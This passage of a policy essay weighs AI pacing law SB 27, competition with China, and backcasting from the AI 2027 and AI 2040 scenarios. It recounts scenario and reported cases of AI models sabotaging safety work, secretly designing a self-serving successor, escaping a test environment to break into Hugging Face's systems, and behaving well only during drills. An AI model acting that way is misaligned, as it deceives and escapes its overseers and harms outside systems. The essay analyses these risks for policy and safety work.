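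The problem is relevant to SB 27 because the agency could set further speed limits, and it would need some measure of capability to do so. Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute, but the bill uses training compute to decide which models to cover. Mowshowitz also discusses another rule, suggested by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, under which a company could not use a model for its own AI research until the model was public. This would close the gap between internal and public models, but Mowshowitz fears that the incentives would be too perverse. For instance, a company eager to use its new model might release it before finishing the safety tests.

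Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about caps set as a fraction of a company's compute. One drawback of such a cap is that the allowance grows with the company. A developer with five times as many chips as another could also use five times as many for capability research, so the cap would preserve the leader's advantage over smaller covered companies.

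This gives some support to critics who suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Mowshowitz expects this objection and replies that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because its main restrictions apply only to frontier developers. The reply is convincing about startups, which would be exempt, but less so about a company that has just passed the $1 billion threshold and must compete with much larger ones under the same percentage.

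Other critics could reject pacing altogether. If Naam is right that the feedback from AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, SB 27 would guard against an explosion that isn't coming soon. It would still delay better models and any medical and economic benefits they would bring. People could keep using existing models, so they would lose only what the better ones could have added, but over a year that could be a lot. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can reasonably consider that loss too great. Supporters have to show that runaway progress is likely enough, or harmful enough, to justify the delay.

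The bill could also be implemented badly, because the agency would have broad power over a fast-moving industry and nobody has tried such a rule before. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but writes that he would not have done so a year ago, for fear that the state might carry it out poorly or too aggressively. He supports it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that the risk of waiting is greater.

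### State law and federal law

Federal legislation could override parts of SB 27. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. People who prefer one national standard to 50 different ones have a reason to support this. But the block would leave pacing to Congress during the period that most worries SB 27's supporters. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a sponsor of SB 27, said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass a comparable law.

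Three other federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the strictest on this point, would require government approval before each release. GPT-2's staged release showed that limiting release need not slow development inside the company, so a federal licence and SB 27's limits on research could complement each other.

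### Whether China would catch up

The strongest objection to any American limit is that Chinese companies would not have to follow it. Parrack accepts that losing the lead would do serious harm but thinks the United States can pace its development because it has a ninefold advantage in AI compute. Besides speeding up research, the extra compute lets the United States use more AI in its economy and armed forces, even if its models are no better than China's.

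Suppose China has one unit of AI compute and spends half of it on research. The United States, with nine units, could match that half unit and have 8.5 left for other uses, 17 times what China would have left. Parrack thinks this would be enough to field several AI defenders for every AI attacker. If three American companies each matched China's research compute separately, the United States would have 15 times as much left as China.

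The advantage is smaller between individual companies, though. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't divide all work into parallel parts. His two figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of research compute. The table applies this rule to an American company under different caps, assuming its Chinese rival spends 64% of its compute on capability research.

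| Share the American company may use | Research compute relative to the rival | Research speed relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 64% (no effective cap) | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 32% | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| 18% | About equal | About equal |
| 15% | 0.8 times | 0.9 times |

A 15% cap would therefore make the American company slightly slower than its rival. But if the American company started six months ahead and neither company copied the other, the rival would need about five years to catch up. On these assumptions, Parrack's argument justifies a cap of about a year.

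Companies copy each other, and a rival that steals a model's weights can catch up almost immediately. Parrack therefore treats better security as essential and notes that American companies are not on track to protect themselves against attacks by a state. Pacing would give them time to improve their security, but they would have to use the time for that.

Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. If four American companies each had 2.25 of the nine units, a 15% cap would let each use about 0.34 units for capability research. A single Chinese project spending 64% of the country's one unit would have almost twice as much. Every American company could thus be at a disadvantage despite the country's large lead in compute, unless the companies could pool their compute too.

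The argument also depends on export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. If the American advantage fell from ninefold to about fourfold, a 15% American cap would leave the two countries with roughly equal research compute. The United States could also lose its lead by accident, for example by underestimating Chinese progress. These dangers are a reason to prefer limits that the government can loosen quickly, as SB 27's quarterly adjustments allow, over a rule fixed for years.

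Parrack adds that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. This is a good argument for a modest slowdown that prevents such accidents. But preventing them can't offset most of a year's delay from a strict cap, since OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than a month.

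### Why domestic limits may not be enough

As the AI Futures Project points out, American limits would also slow Chinese companies, which rely partly on American models and algorithms. The effect should be strongest while those companies are close behind and copying a lot. It would weaken if they caught up, because they would then have less to gain from American methods and have to find new ones themselves.

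Both arguments support a temporary domestic slowdown, but neither shows that the United States could slow down alone for many years. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might gain a year or so if things went very well. They would use the time to do safety research, prevent dangerous concentrations of power, and obtain longer-lasting federal and international limits. The group's own international plan puts coordination between countries before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks starting at home may work better.

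Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a limit on development would require much more, because each government would need evidence that the other's companies were obeying it. SB 27's monthly reports could give both countries practice in measuring how companies use their compute. However, China would have little reason to trust American figures that nobody had independently checked. Verification would have to start well before October 2028 to help with an agreement in the next year or two.

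## AI 2027 and AI 2040 as exercises in working backwards from an unwanted future

SB 27 would cap research compute from April 2027, but outside checks on companies' figures would begin only 18 months later. Whether those dates are early enough depends on when the danger arrives and how long each safeguard takes to build. Planners can work this out by backcasting, which means starting from a described future and working back to the steps that would bring it about or prevent it.

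Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project contain most of the material needed to work backwards from an unwanted future. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control of AI. *AI 2040* (2026) describes how governments might prevent this under a proposal called Plan A.

### Backcasting and forecasting

The method comes from energy policy. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, researchers asked experts to describe a desirable energy future and analysed how feasible it was, as Wilson, Tansey and Leroy recount in *Integrated Backcasting*. John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). In *Futures under glass* (1990), he proposed using it for environmental and development problems over 20 to 100 years.

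Forecasters try to work out which future is likely, whereas Robinson, as quoted by Geurs and van Wee, wanted to know "how desirable (energy) futures can be attained". For example, *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) started from the British government's goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 60% below their 1990 level by 2050, and outlined different ways to get there. If emissions had still been at their 1990 level in 2008, they would have had to fall by about 2.2% a year to meet the goal, or 2.8% a year if the cuts had started ten years later.

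Planners can also start from a future they want to avoid, which makes one part of the task easier. Reaching a goal may require every step to succeed, but if a disaster depends on five events, preventing any one of them is enough. The procedure is:

1. Describe the unwanted outcome precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened.
2. List the events it depends on, working backwards from the last.
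3. For each event, find a safeguard that would prevent it.
4. Estimate how long each safeguard takes to build, and which ones have to wait for others.
5. Compare the result with the time left:

delay needed = time to build + safety margin − time until the danger

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, planners want a three-month margin, and the danger is a year away. Someone then has to delay the danger by nine months. If the danger is 30 months away, nobody has to slow down, but work on the safeguard must start within nine months.

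The last step needs a forecast, and *AI 2027* provides one. It was written forwards, one period at a time, with the aim of predicting accurately. *AI 2040* is a recommendation. A planner can take the unwanted future from *AI 2027* and the safeguards from *AI 2040*, although neither is strictly a backcast.

### How people lose control in AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI models mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and OpenBrain does not release the model. China steals the weights in February, which heightens the sense of an arms race.

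In March OpenBrain finds a way for its models to reason in long lists of numbers instead of text, so people can no longer easily follow their thinking. The resulting model, Agent-3, is better at programming than any human. It appears to become more honest during training, but the safety team can't rule out that it has become better at lying. By June the company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, and most of its staff can't usefully contribute.

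Agent-4 arrives in September and speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it has acquired aims that differ from OpenBrain's. The less capable Agent-3 has to supervise it. Researchers find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work. After a leak to the press, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with the Chinese company DeepCent only two months behind.

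AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests, and officials come to trust the successor as an adviser. By the end of December 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to regain control.

### The scenario's dates and what happened

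| Event in the scenario | Date in the scenario | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster at the leading company | Early 2026 | In August, Anthropic put its overall speedup from AI at just under twofold |
| The leading company withholds a model with dangerous abilities | January 2027 | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but released a filtered successor to everyone in June |
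| A model could break into servers and copy itself there | January 2027 | In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| AI models stop reasoning in readable text | March 2027 | Developers still monitored models partly by reading their reasoning |
| AI can do all the programming of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, but people still mostly chose what to work on |

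The speedup is close to the scenario's, although the two measures differ. *AI 2027* counts only faster progress in algorithms, which its authors take to be about half of all progress. If compute grows at its usual rate and AI speeds up algorithms by a factor *m*, then:

overall speedup = 0.5 + 0.5 × *m*

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, which would require *m* to be 2.8, close to the threefold speedup the scenario gives for January 2027. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, would require an *m* of only 1.8. Both values of *m* are too high if extra compute caused part of the acceleration.

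Models are much further behind AI 2027's forecast for the length of task they can complete. AI 2027 said that if the trend kept getting steeper, models might by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% reliability. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about six more doublings, or 22 months at the current rate. Programming could still become fully automated sooner, because nobody knows how long a time horizon that requires.

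In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. Its authors didn't treat every date in it as their best guess. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, and in July 2025 they made their median for fully automated programming 1.5 years later still. Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved earlier again, and his current median for fully automated AI research is May 2027, three months before the scenario's date.

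### The links that Plan A tries to break

*AI 2040* begins on a similar path, with superintelligence due in 2030. In the late 2020s the US government concludes that it can't control the situation while it is racing China, and the two countries make a deal that delays superintelligence to 2040. *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the scenario, and Alexander's introduction together give this order of events:

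1. Each country declares its AI chips, and the world temporarily stops training new models.
2. Inspectors trace undeclared chips through sales records. Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres that the other can audit, and send new chips there too.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the weights private.
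4. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these models work on alignment, and development goes further only once people are confident that the problem is solved.

| Link in *AI 2027* | How Plan A tries to break it |
|---|---|
| Fear of China makes stopping too costly | Both countries accept the same limits and can check that the other obeys them |
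| A company automates AI research in secret | Companies publish their research, and auditors monitor the data centres |
| Capability outruns human understanding | Training first stops, then continues under a rising ceiling |
| Overseers can't follow what a model is thinking | With less pressure to race, companies keep its reasoning readable |
| A misaligned model gains trust and designs its successor | Models work in secure data centres under the supervision of AI models from other companies and countries |

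Plan A depends on verification, because neither government trusts the other. The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring the data centres doesn't exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one to two years to prepare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how states could oversee large AI projects without exposing confidential information, and identify major unsolved research problems.

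Those lead times give a rough idea of how much delay Plan A needs. If engineers had started in July 2026, when *AI 2040* came out, the equipment would be ready between July 2027 and July 2028, two to 14 months after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research. The year or so that SB 27 might gain in the best case would cover most of that range but leave little time to negotiate the treaty and install the equipment.

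The deal can't last indefinitely either. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia survived for decades, but the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips is another danger, though AI 2040 calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Plan A therefore aims to solve alignment within a decade or two.

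*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely, a stricter alternative that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Its supporters accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the halt would be costly for industry. Plan S is the better choice if the treaty is likely to last and more capable models would add little to safety research. Plan A makes more sense if neither is true. The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A, but Lifland wants governments to try for either.

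### Whether the deal would work

AI 2040 assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they would in real life. It predicts that China would accept an enforced tie because China has similar fears about AI and is losing the race. This reasoning would be much weaker if China caught up before the talks.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A assumes away political conflict, and criticises how it would enforce the treaty. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's if the deal collapsed. The owner would destroy its chips first to stop its rival from taking them. Friedman argues that such exposed facilities could tempt a government to strike early, or lead it to destroy them during a false alarm.

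Destroying the chips matters because Plan A creates a compute overhang. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the deal held software back. Even if both sides destroyed 99% of the 2040 total, they would still have about 100 times as much as at the start. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion could then be much faster than the one the deal prevented. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if both verification and chip destruction are reliable.

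*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing, but lacks procedures for making decisions. Two governments could agree on exactly what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is safe to raise the ceiling.

### A smaller example: Amodei's botnet

A backcast can cover a single danger rather than the whole future of AI. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei warns that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. By his estimate, the danger begins between March and September 2027.

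Working backwards, the botnet persists because nobody can clear the hijacked machines quickly enough. The agents could hijack them because the machines' owners had not fixed flaws in the software. They reached those machines because a developer failed to contain the agents or shut them down in time. The agents attacked because their training had not taught them to leave outsiders alone.

Amodei doesn't say how long each safeguard would take, so the lead times below are rough assumptions. They are counted from September 2026 and include no safety margin.

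| Safeguard | Time to build | Delay needed if the danger begins in March 2027 | Delay needed if it begins in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, monitoring and a tested shutdown | 4 months | None | None |
| Outside evaluators who check these measures at every frontier company | 9 months | 3 months | None |
| A rehearsed plan for clearing hijacked machines | 12 months | 6 months | None |
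| Repairs to widely used software, with most users protected | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Much better alignment methods | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

Four months is about as long as OpenAI took to rebuild its containment after the Hugging Face incident. The estimate for repairs may be optimistic, since only about a tenth of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software reached a maintainer in nearly five months. The alignment estimate leads to a delay of 12 to 18 months, consistent with the extra year or two Amodei hopes pacing will provide.

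Containment is therefore the only safeguard that developers can be fairly sure of finishing in time, and they had to start by November 2026 to have it ready by March. Work on better alignment methods would have needed to start in March 2025. But containment has to work at every company. If five companies each had an independent 95% chance of containing their agents throughout the dangerous period, there would be a 23% chance that at least one failed. This is a strong argument for outside evaluators, even though checking every company takes longer.

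A waiting period of 60 to 90 days might give evaluators most of the three months they need in the worst case. A strict compute cap might provide the year needed for software repairs. However, the AI Futures Project modelled how much these rules would delay automated AI research, and the rules might delay hacking skills by more or less than that.

Containment by the leading companies also does not cover models that anyone can download. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If that holds, people could have comparable agents on their own computers between July 2027 and April 2028. Software repairs that take until March 2028 might come too late for these agents too, so the repairs should begin before containment is finished.

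### What detailed scenarios get wrong

A long, detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. The outcome may still be likely, because other sequences could lead to it. A safeguard that blocks only one sequence may therefore offer little protection.

*AI 2027* has a single dominant American company, OpenBrain, but by early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead. The AI Futures Project therefore gave OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). If OpenBrain stops using a dangerous model in that scenario, its rivals can carry on, so a safeguard that relies on one company's restraint works much less well. Monitoring all large data centres would still help.

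Planners can look for safeguards that work in many scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against all of them. Even a varied set of scenarios can leave out an important possibility. A reader of *AI 2040* noticed that it never considers a government takeover of the AI companies, although politicians might find one attractive.

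Another weakness is that the length of the delay needed depends heavily on uncertain timing. *AI 2027* allows nine months between fully automated programming and superintelligence, but gives a plausible range from a fifth of that time to five times as long. If a safeguard takes two years and work starts when programming becomes fully automated, the delay needed is 15 months at the scenario's pace, about 22 months at the fastest pace, and none at the slowest.

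### Foresight and learning by experience

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment takes the opposite approach, which is to learn from real use. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria is also a warning against preparing too early. The Hugging Face incident supports this view to some extent, because it prompted OpenAI to build safeguards that people could have recommended years earlier but the company had not put in place.

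The AI Futures Project wants risk assessments to look ahead because people can learn only from failures they survive. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people could learn exactly what they had done wrong and still be unable to correct it. The earlier warning signs were ambiguous, so anyone who waited for clear evidence would act too late.

This is a convincing reason to prepare in advance for irreversible disasters, such as an AI takeover, which nobody could learn from afterwards. But it doesn't show which disasters to prepare for, and it is weaker for harms that people can recover from. Amodei's botnet would cause extremely expensive damage, but people could probably learn from it.

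Google DeepMind's safety plan combines the two approaches. Because Shah and colleagues expect capability to grow without large jumps, they plan only a few increases in scale ahead and correct their assumptions by testing current models. This amounts to a series of short backcasts, each based on better evidence than the last.

OpenAI's experience in September 2026 illustrates why both are necessary. The company had foreseen that a model might escape, but it learned only from a real escape that its automatic shutdown didn't work, which a drill could also have revealed.

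Drills are much less useful against a model that recognises them and behaves well until they are over. Researchers can partly address this problem by deliberately training a deceptive model under controlled conditions and checking whether their methods detect or correct it. OpenBrain's safety team does this in *AI 2027*, but its methods fail to correct the worst cases, and the company carries on anyway.
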